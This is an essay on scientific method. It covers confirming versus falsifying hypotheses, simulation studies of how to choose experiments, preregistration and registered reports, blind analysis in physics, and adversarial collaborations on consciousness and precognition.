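Wason always correctly told his students whether their numbers fit the rule, but a scientist's equipment may produce a wrong result, so a single contrary result no longer refutes a guess. Suppose that one answer in ten is wrong, and a student drops her guess at the first "no" to a positive test. If her guess is correct, she has a 65 per cent chance of abandoning it within ten such tests.

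She can do better by repeating the test. Suppose she gives her guess a probability of 0.7, and that if it is wrong, the set she tries still has an even chance of fitting the real rule.

| Answers to the same test | Probability of her guess afterwards |
|---|---|
| No | 0.32 |
| No, then no again | 0.05 |
| No, then yes | 0.70 |

A second "no" nearly settles the matter, while a "yes" cancels the first answer. This assumes that the mistakes are independent, but a badly adjusted instrument may repeat the same error. To treat her hypothesis and its rivals fairly, she would also need to repeat some of the tests that supported her hypothesis.

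In the early 1990s, the psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent a year following four leading molecular biology laboratories and recording their meetings. About half of the results surprised the scientists. They usually suspected their methods first, and began to rethink their hypotheses when similar surprises kept appearing or when colleagues at the meetings suggested other explanations. This roughly matches the advice in the table, although few of them probably learned it from logic. When Kern, Mirels and Hinshaw gave 72 scientists a set of reasoning problems in 1983, nearly half failed to recognise that *modus tollens*, the form of argument behind falsification, is valid. Dunbar did not compare these laboratories with unsuccessful ones, so we can't tell from his observations how much their way of handling surprises contributed to their success.

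### Confirming early and disconfirming late

Based on results from the simulated universe, Tweney and his colleagues suggested that people should try to confirm a hypothesis early on and try to disconfirm it later. At the beginning, a researcher knows too little to interpret a failure, and she may need some theory, even a false one, to notice any regularity. Once she has a theory that works fairly well, she can learn more from a failure.

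Dunbar found some support for this in an experiment with a simulated genetics laboratory, based on the work of the biologists Jacques Monod and François Jacob. He first taught 20 people about genes that switch other genes on, then asked them to find out how a different set of genes worked. These genes switched others off. At the end, 13 people still believed that these genes switched others on, and three more kept part of that idea.

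Everyone who found the answer began by trying to confirm the wrong hypothesis and got surprising results. They then set out to explain the surprises, while the others kept adding to their original hypothesis to make the results fit. In a second experiment, Dunbar included a gene that did switch others on, so people could confirm their first idea. More of them discovered the genes that switched others off than in the first experiment. Dunbar argued that once they had found what they were looking for, they were free to think about the results that did not fit.

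How people judge a test also depends on what they know. Kareev and Halberstadt asked participants to judge how useful other people's tests were in Wason's task. Participants who did not know the rule preferred positive tests. Those who knew it preferred tests that refuted the hypothesis, especially by revealing a new set that fitted the rule. Such a refutation gives a researcher something to build on, whereas others only rule out her hypothesis without suggesting a new one.

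Tweney concluded from Michael Faraday's laboratory diary that Faraday looked for confirmation while an idea was new, passing over experiments that failed, and tried to refute the idea once he had enough evidence for it. Nickerson gives much the same description of Faraday as an example of confirmation bias, but Tweney considers the early search for confirmation a good strategy because Faraday later tried to refute his ideas. Blondlot also began by confirming his idea about N-rays, but sceptical visitors had to refute it. So a scientist who plans to confirm first needs to know when to stop confirming, and we cannot learn from Faraday's success how he judged that.

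Garavan and colleagues designed their experiment partly to test Tweney's suggestion. They gave some of their students information meant to put them in the position of someone who already understood much of the universe, to see if falsification would then work better. The information made no difference, apparently because few students paid attention to it.

### Choosing experiments at random

Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman used a computer simulation to compare ways of choosing which experiments to run. They published the final version of their paper, *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*, in the journal *Collective Intelligence* in February 2026.

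They created artificial worlds in which each thing had several measurable properties. They illustrate this with an alien species whose members differ in height, weight, brain size and memory. Some properties are related, and the members fall into clusters, so an agent that discovers the pattern can describe them briefly. Each agent's theory was a small neural network that compressed an observation into fewer numbers and then tried to reconstruct the original from them. The theory's error was greater when the reconstruction was worse.

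In each experiment, an agent chose a value for one property, such as a certain brain size, and observed the other properties of an alien that had it. Agents adjusted their theories after each observation and could also share observations or theories. Those who used a strategy began with ten random observations and afterwards chose at random 10 per cent of the time.

Dubova and colleagues measured how well the agents' theories described the data the agents had collected, which is all that real scientists can check. They also measured how well the theories described a representative sample of the whole world. The table gives the average error for each strategy compared with random choice, from 9,060 simulations. A negative figure means a smaller error than random choice, but the units have no meaning outside the model.

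| Strategy | Where the agent looks next | Error on the agents' own data | Error on the whole world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Anywhere | 0 | 0 |
| Novelty | Far from anything seen so far | +158 | +262 |
| Disagreement and falsification | Near data that her theory explains badly and another agent's theory predicts differently | −282 | +582 |
| Falsification | Near data that her theory explains badly | −276 | +657 |
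| Disagreement | Near data on which two agents' theories differ | −405 | +667 |
| Disagreement and confirmation | Near data that her theory explains well and another agent's theory predicts differently | −431 | +720 |
| Confirmation | Near data that her theory explains well | −433 | +1,228 |

Choosing experiments at random produced the best theories of the world. Trying to falsify a theory worked clearly better than trying to confirm it, as Popper would have expected, but worse than choosing at random. The agents themselves would have judged confirmation the best strategy and random choice one of the worst. Agents who let their theories guide them collected a narrower range of data. This data was easier to describe, but it rarely included the observations that would have shown how poor their theories were. Seeking novelty instead led agents to collect too many unusual cases.

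An agent could not easily have discovered the problem, because across all the simulations, groups whose theories fitted their own data better also tended to describe the world better, with a rank correlation of 0.35. A good fit was generally a good sign, but it was misleading for comparing strategies. Dubova and colleagues also tried giving the agents fewer observations, or good theories to start with. Agents who used their theories to choose experiments did no better than those who chose at random in either case.

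### How far the simulation applies to science

In this model, "falsification" means only that the agent makes new observations near one that her theory already explains badly. An astronomer who did this in 1919 would have gone on measuring Mercury's orbit. Eddington instead tested a risky prediction about something nobody had measured before, which is the kind of test Popper recommended. None of the strategies in the table makes that kind of test. The search for disagreement comes closest, because it looks for cases where two theories predict different results, but it too stays near old observations.

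A failed prediction also has little effect in the model, because the agents never reject a theory and only adjust it slightly after each observation. Refuting a theory outright, which was the aim of Platt's crucial experiments, therefore has no special value in the model.

The model's measure of success also favors choosing experiments at random. It scores theories by their average error on a representative sample of the world, and random experiments supply a representative sample to learn from. This is a fair test if scientists want to describe typical cases, but sometimes the rare cases matter most. Newton's and Einstein's theories make almost the same predictions about nearly everything an astronomer could have observed in 1919. They differ on how much starlight bends as it passes close to the sun, but an astronomer who pointed a telescope at random would almost never have observed this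 during an eclipse.

In *An Evaluation of Experimental Sampling Strategies for Autonomous Empirical Research* (2023), Musslick, Hewson and colleagues, including Dubova, removed some of these limitations. They replaced the clusters of artificial data with four established models of human thinking, including models of how people choose between gambles and how they name the ink colour of a word like "green" printed in red. A program tried to learn each model's behaviour from 50 rounds of ten simulated experiments. Under the falsification strategy, the program could choose any experiments in the possible range, and it chose those where it predicted the current theory would be most wrong.

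With this better definition, falsification beat random choice for the gambles, with an error about 2 per cent smaller, but did worse for the other three models, with errors about 4, 23 and 25 per cent larger. Choosing experiments on which two theories disagreed was worse than random choice for all four models. Musslick and colleagues also attribute the poor results to the narrow range of data that these strategies collect. The theories were simple equations that could not match the models exactly. This may have added to the problem, because a program that looks for its worst errors may keep returning to errors it cannot correct.

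Both simulations give the agents a complete list of possible experiments, which scientists don't have. In *How much should theories guide learning through experiments?*, a 2022 blog post about an early version of Dubova's paper, Jessica Hullman considers a researcher who wants to know which kinds of chart people read most accurately. To choose an experiment at random, the researcher would first have to decide what counts as a kind of chart, a reading task and a suitable set of data, and these decisions depend on ideas about what matters. The researcher might also think a choice was random when a hunch had influenced it.

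Dubova replied in the comments that perfectly neutral experiments are probably impossible, but that perfect falsification may be too. She added that philosophers had defended theory-driven strategies only with verbal arguments. She also said that she and her colleagues had expected falsification and crucial experiments to work best before they ran the simulations. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Reassessing the scientific method* (2026), she thinks it is too early for scientists to give up carefully designed experiments.

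Hullman agrees that researchers with a hunch can end up studying too narrow a range of cases. One reader of the post gave an example from research on strategic games. Researchers disagreed about whether the Nash equilibrium, a standard concept from game theory, predicts people's choices well. Each side's experiments supported its own view because each side chose games that favored that view. Other researchers therefore proposed testing the prediction on randomly chosen games.

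A theory still plays a part in such a test, because it determines which games count. Hullman favours a compromise of this kind and takes an example from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer. To find out whether people are overconfident, a researcher might ask them whether Rome or New York is further south, and how sure they are. Many people wrongly choose Rome because it is warmer. A researcher who asks only questions like this will find a lot of overconfidence. She would learn more about people's usual judgement by listing the world's large cities and drawing pairs from the list at random.

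## Whether rules that expose a theory to failure change the results

Advice to look for refutations often makes little difference, and a researcher who follows it can still explain away or leave out any she finds. Scientists have therefore tried rules that depend less on the researcher's attitude. She can commit to an analysis before seeing the data, analyse the data without knowing which answer they favour, or let her opponents help design the test.

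### Committing to a plan

A researcher preregisters a study by putting a dated description of her hypothesis and planned analysis in a registry before she sees the data. Readers can then compare the plan with the report to see whether she switched outcomes, collected more data than planned or searched through groups of patients. Maziarz's *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* describes a 2011 simulation by Joseph Simmons and colleagues of a researcher who could vary five things, such as which of two outcomes to use and whether to add more observations. Together, these choices raised the chance of a false positive from 5 per cent to over 60 per cent. With that false-positive rate, a positive result could raise a theory's probability from 0.3 to at most 0.42, instead of 0.90.

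Preregistration does not stop the researcher from abandoning a study that fails, or a journal from rejecting it. According to *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research*, 98 per cent of antidepressant trials with positive results were published, but only 48 per cent of those with negative results. Registered reports are meant to prevent this. Reviewers judge the question and methods before the researcher collects any data. If they approve, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the result, provided she follows the plan. The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and *Practical routes to preregistration* reports that more than 300 journals now offer it.

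### 44 per cent against 96 per cent

In 2021 Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared ordinary psychology papers with registered reports. The first hypothesis was supported in 96 per cent of the 152 ordinary papers and 44 per cent of the 71 registered reports, according to *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026).

Some of this gap has causes other than bias. Many of the registered reports were replications, which researchers often run because they doubt the original finding. Excluding replications raises the figure for registered reports to 50 per cent, so replications explain about 6 of the 52 percentage points. Researchers may also choose registered reports to test other hypotheses they doubt, since the journal will publish the study even if the hypothesis fails.

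Riskier hypotheses are unlikely to explain the whole gap, though. Psychologists commonly aim for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, so even if every hypothesis in the ordinary papers had been true, such tests would have missed the effect a fifth of the time. At least 16 of the 52 points would then have to come from something else, such as unpublished failures or flexible analysis. Differences in the hypotheses, including the replications, could in principle explain the other 36.

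Unpublished failures may not fully explain the rest. If psychologists published successes and failures at the same rates as the antidepressant researchers, a true success rate of 44 per cent would look like 62 per cent in print. It would look like 96 per cent only if they published about one failure in thirty.

The two sets of papers also mostly came from different journals. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, matched each of 170 registered reports with two ordinary papers from the same journal and period, on as similar a topic as possible. She counted every hypothesis, because researchers may put their successes first in ordinary papers. On average, the results at least partly supported 46 per cent of the hypotheses in a registered report and 78 per cent of those in an ordinary paper. O'Mahony could not rule out that researchers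 had registered their riskier ideas, and the people who classified the results knew which papers were registered reports.

There is some evidence against another explanation, that registered reports fail more often because they are worse experiments and miss real effects. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar subjects. They judged the registered reports to be more rigorous, and the ordinary papers did not score higher on any of 19 criteria.

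### Comparisons in other fields

Studies published in 2026 mostly found smaller gaps. Tsai, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports*, studied sport and exercise science but found only ten registered reports with a hypothesis. Bennett, Blake and colleagues (2026), in *The Uptake of Preregistration*, examined 2,006 papers in the same field, 201 of them preregistered. In psychology, Olmo van den Akker and colleagues had earlier found no significant difference between ordinary preregistered studies and those that were not preregistered.

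Parapsychology, the study of supposed psychic abilities, has used such rules for longer. *Registered reports* (Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot, 2019) examines a journal that in 1976 began accepting some studies before their results existed. *Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) examines a registry in Edinburgh whose staff review each study plan and do not let researchers withdraw it once testing has begun.

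| Comparison | Kind of registration | Hypotheses supported, registered | Hypotheses supported, others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues, psychology | Registered reports | 44% | 96% |
| O'Mahony, psychology and health | Registered reports | 46% | 78% |
| Tsai and colleagues, sport | Registered reports | 54% | 79% |
| Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot, parapsychology | Early registered reports | 8% | 28% |
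| Wiseman and Watt, parapsychology | Registry that reviews plans | 16% | 47% |
| Bennett and colleagues, sport | Ordinary preregistration | 46% | 57% |
| Van den Akker and colleagues, psychology | Ordinary preregistration | about 68% | about 68% |

The rows count hypotheses in different ways, so the gaps are only roughly comparable. But the gap is larger wherever somebody reviewed the plan beforehand. Wiseman and Watt suggest that registration works only when it involves real scrutiny. Researchers willing to submit to scrutiny may also differ from those who are not.

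Parapsychology provides a useful check because most scientists doubt that any of its effects exist. If none does, about 5 per cent of tests should succeed by chance. Both of Wiseman and Watt's groups of studies tested for the same kinds of ability, so the gap between them is less likely to be due to one group testing riskier hypotheses. The registered studies came much closer to 5 per cent but still exceeded it. Poor randomisation, or ways for volunteers to pick up the answer through their ordinary senses, could explain some of the remaining successes. The registry's results may also be incomplete, since researchers had not yet reported the results of eight studies and had discontinued another five.

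Only an experiment that assigned studies at random to one format or the other could separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the kind of researcher who accepts them. Few experiments have tested such reforms. *Open science interventions to improve reproducibility and replicability of research*, a 2025 review, found 105 studies of attempts to make research more reliable, only five of them randomised. In *NSF Science of Science Proposal*, Nosek (2022) proposed a randomised trial of registered reports. Lakens's research group, Meta Eindhoven, concedes that it is difficult to show by experiment that either reform leads to better studies.

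### Plans that researchers do not follow

Ordinary preregistration may have little effect partly because researchers often depart from their plans. Bennett and colleagues found that in 93 of 134 preregistered papers that stated a hypothesis, the original plan contained a different hypothesis or none. Peter Clayson, a psychologist at the University of South Florida, checked 92 published studies of electrical activity in the brain against their plans. According to The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*, only 15 had followed their plans completely. Clayson thinks most of the researchers were short of time, not dishonest, and did not expect small changes to matter.

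A change of plan can be sensible, for example if a machine breaks down, but readers need to know about it. The blog Absolutely Maybe describes a study by Aline Claesen and colleagues of 27 preregistered papers. The researchers followed their plan or reported every departure from it in only three papers. Fourteen papers included analyses that the researchers had not registered, and they disclosed this in only three of those. Some of the departures were trivial, but preregistration is supposed to reveal undisclosed extra analyses.

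### Hiding the answer from the analyst

Physicists use another method, in which they can adjust an analysis after seeing the data but can't see the answer until they have finished. They had good reason to worry that knowing the answer could bias them. *Confirmation Bias and Organized Skepticism* describes the Davis-Barnes effect, a supposed interaction between alpha particles and electrons that physicists reported around 1930. When the chemist Irving Langmuir visited the laboratory and had an assistant conceal whether the voltage was on, the observer's counts no longer matched the voltage.

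Knowing what earlier experiments found can bias physicists in a subtler way. In a 1974 lecture, Richard Feynman said that Millikan's figure for the charge of the electron was slightly too low, and that later measurements rose only gradually towards the right value. He thought that physicists who got a figure far above Millikan's looked for a mistake, while those who got one close to his did not look so hard. This uneven checking would have biased the results even if every correction was justified.

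Frank Dunnington guarded against bias in the 1930s when he measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. The result depended on an angle in his apparatus. He asked his machinist to set the angle near 340 degrees but not tell him the exact figure, and he measured it only when the rest of the work was complete.

Physicists now usually have a computer add a secret number to the result. Suppose the data give a value of 10 and the secret number is 37, so the analyst sees 47. If she corrects for a faulty detector and the figure changes to 45, she knows the correction lowers the result by 2. She can also check whether different parts of the data agree, because the computer adds 37 to each of them. But she cannot tell whether the correction brings the result closer to the value she expects. When she and her colleagues are satisfied with the analysis, they agree to make no more changes,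 then subtract the 37.

The KTeV experiment at Fermilab used this method in the 1990s to measure a slight difference between the behaviour of matter and antimatter. An earlier Fermilab experiment had measured about 7 ten-thousandths, which was compatible with no effect, while a rival experiment at CERN, the European physics laboratory, had measured 23. The KTeV physicists concealed their result by adding a secret number and possibly reversing the sign, so they could not tell whether a correction raised or lowered it. When they revealed the true value in 1999, it was 28, which agreed with the CERN result but not with the earlier Fermilab one.

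Blind analysis cannot correct faulty equipment. In 2011 physicists on the OPERA experiment timed neutrinos, particles that pass easily through rock, on their way from CERN to a laboratory in Italy. To blind the analysis, they used out-of-date timing corrections, which made the neutrinos seem to arrive about 1,050 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. After they put in the right corrections, the neutrinos were still 60 nanoseconds early. A badly connected cable turned out to have caused most of the error.

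The method is rare elsewhere, even in research where the data can be analysed in many ways. *Brain Association Studies in 2024* reviewed 515 studies that looked for links between the brain and psychological traits, and none reported using it. Only 26 mentioned a preregistration. Of these, 81 per cent reported at least one significant link, compared with 97 per cent of the others.

### Two theories of consciousness

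A researcher can follow her plan exactly and still deny, when the prediction fails, that the experiment was a fair test of her theory. Opponents who design an experiment together try to agree beforehand on what would be a fair test. The largest recent attempt tested two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. According to The New York Times (2025), Lucia Melloni and other neuroscientists began planning it in 2018.

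The global neuronal workspace theory of Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues holds that we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a central part in this. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory holds that consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a system affect one another, and its supporters expect to find it mainly at the back of the brain.

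Supporters of both theories agreed with neutral researchers on what each theory predicted and what would count as a failure. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions*, two years before the final report. The neutral researchers, called the Cogitate Consortium, showed 256 people pictures such as faces and objects for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. They recorded brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors and, in some patients, electrodes already implanted inside the skull for medical reasons.

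Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, reported that each theory had some successes and at least one important failure.

| Question | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers read what the person sees? | Predicted the prefrontal cortex. Partly right: it showed whether a picture was a face or an object, but not which way it faced. | Predicted the back of the brain, with nothing added by the prefrontal cortex. Right. |
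| How does activity change over time? | Predicted a burst in the prefrontal cortex when the picture appears and another when it vanishes. The second was generally missing. | Predicted activity at the back of the brain for as long as the picture lasts. Right in some areas. |
| Which areas become synchronised? | Predicted brief synchrony between the front and back. Partly right. | Predicted lasting synchrony within the back. Wrong. |

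Tononi's side claimed that the results supported their theory overall, and blamed the missing synchrony on the measurements. The patients' doctors had chosen where to put the electrodes, and only 12 were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. Tononi's side added that the synchrony might occur at lower frequencies than predicted, and that the final analysis had included electrodes the original plan would have excluded.

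It is harder to blame the equipment for the workspace theory's failure. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* points out that the same places in the prefrontal cortex responded strongly when a picture appeared, and other parts of the brain responded when it vanished. Supporters of the workspace theory have published their own reading of the data. They could still argue that participants were not conscious of the moment the picture vanished, since nothing in the task depended on it, but these supporters had accepted the prediction beforehand.

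So the agreement made the excuses easier to judge, though it did not solve Duhem's problem. Suppose a reader gives a theory a probability of 0.3, and both sides agree that a signal has a 0.8 chance of appearing if the theory is true and a 0.3 chance if it is false. If no signal appears, the reader should lower the probability to 0.11. If the theory's supporters then persuade him that, with so few electrodes, the chances were really 0.5 and 0.2, he should lower it only to 0.21. He can ask why they did not say so earlier, and they may have a good answer, because nobody knew the number of electrodes when the two sides made the agreement.

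The consortium did not declare a winner. *Rethinking Consciousness* (Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics, 2025) reported that the results challenged core assumptions of both theories. The collaboration did not end the hostility either. In 2023, after the first results became public, 124 researchers signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test both theories in monkeys and mice, where researchers can choose where to put the electrodes.

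Even a complete success would have been only modest evidence for either theory. Other theories also give the prefrontal cortex an important role, and someone can expect conscious experience to depend on the back of the brain without accepting Tononi's mathematics.

### Believers and sceptics test precognition

The Transparent Psi Project addressed an easier question, whether people can sense a future event. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem had reported an experiment in which 100 students guessed which of two curtains on a screen hid an erotic picture. A computer chose the picture's position only after each guess. The students were right 53.1 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

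Zoltan Kekecs and colleagues repeated the experiment and published the results in 2023. A panel that included believers and sceptics helped to design it, and the journal accepted the plan in advance. To guard against people changing the data, the researchers had their software send each result directly to a public archive and had outside auditors check the project. More than 2,000 people made about 38,000 guesses and were right 49.89 per cent of the time.

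With that many guesses, chance alone would usually keep the result within half a percentage point of 50. If people could guess correctly 53 per cent of the time, the result would be about twelve standard errors too low. The experiment is therefore very strong evidence against an effect as large as Bem's. It could not rule out an advantage of a fifth of a percentage point, and the researchers accepted that psychic ability might be very rare or depend on some unrecognised condition. A believer can always say this, but must then give up Bem's result as evidence that ordinary students have the ability.

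### Good plans for weak tests

Critics of preregistration point out that researchers can also introduce bias when they choose what to test. In *Questionable Metascience Practices*, Rubin (2023) imagines someone who registers how many times she will toss a coin and the rule "heads I win, tails you lose". She follows her plan and reports every toss, but the test is worthless. A psychologist can do something similar by registering a prediction that one group will score higher than another, the kind of prediction Meehl criticised.

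The evidence supports this criticism. O'Mahony found that only about 8 per cent of registered reports tested competing hypotheses, the same proportion as among ordinary papers, and that registered reports did not state their hypotheses more clearly. So reviewing plans in advance had not led psychologists to follow Platt's advice to test rival explanations against each other.

Defenders reply that preregistration was never supposed to improve a theory. Lakens and his colleagues say that it helps other scientists judge how severe a test was. Anyone who reads the coin-tosser's plan can see that her prediction could not fail, and a journal can reject the plan.

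Rubin disputes even this more modest claim. *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity in Popper's Philosophy* (2024) argues that preregistration may help people judge severity as Mayo defines it, but not as Popper did. For Popper, a test is severe if the prediction would be unlikely without the theory, and people can judge that no matter when the researcher wrote her plan. Rubin adds that preregistration stops helping even on Mayo's definition if researchers may depart from their plans. If they change the analysis because of something in the data, nobody knows how often the procedure would produce a false success. Researchers often depart from their plans, so this is a serious objection to ordinary preregistration, but it has less force against registered reports, where an editor has to approve any change.

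Mayo agrees that writing a hypothesis down in advance is not always necessary. In *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026), on her blog Error Statistics, she gives the example of police who search a complete DNA database for a match to a sample from a crime. They have no suspect until they see the data, but a match is still strong evidence if the test almost never matches the wrong person. A search for a group of patients that a drug seems to help does not have this low error rate.

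Mayo also asks why Bayesians should support preregistration, since their likelihood ratios do not depend on when a researcher chose her hypothesis. The statistician Richard Royall held that the chance of misleading evidence matters when scientists plan a study, but not when they interpret the results. Bayesians can also say that a preregistered plan helps readers check whether a researcher has reported only her successes.

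Maziarz argues that published studies could still contradict each other even if researchers made perfect plans and followed them exactly. Journals favor surprising results, and results often depend on small details of the design. After one team reports that a treatment works, a second team can gain attention by preregistering a version of the experiment in which the treatment is likely to fail. Maziarz calls this "pre-hacking", and it can happen even when both teams report honestly what they did. Opponents can avoid it by agreeing on a single design, but few researchers do this.

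Some journals put a badge on preregistered papers, and the psychologist E. David Klonsky worries that readers will treat it as a sign of quality, according to *On the Use and Misuses of Preregistration*. Readers would still have to compare the paper with the plan to find out whether the researchers followed it completely, and most researchers in Clayson's sample had not completely followed theirs.
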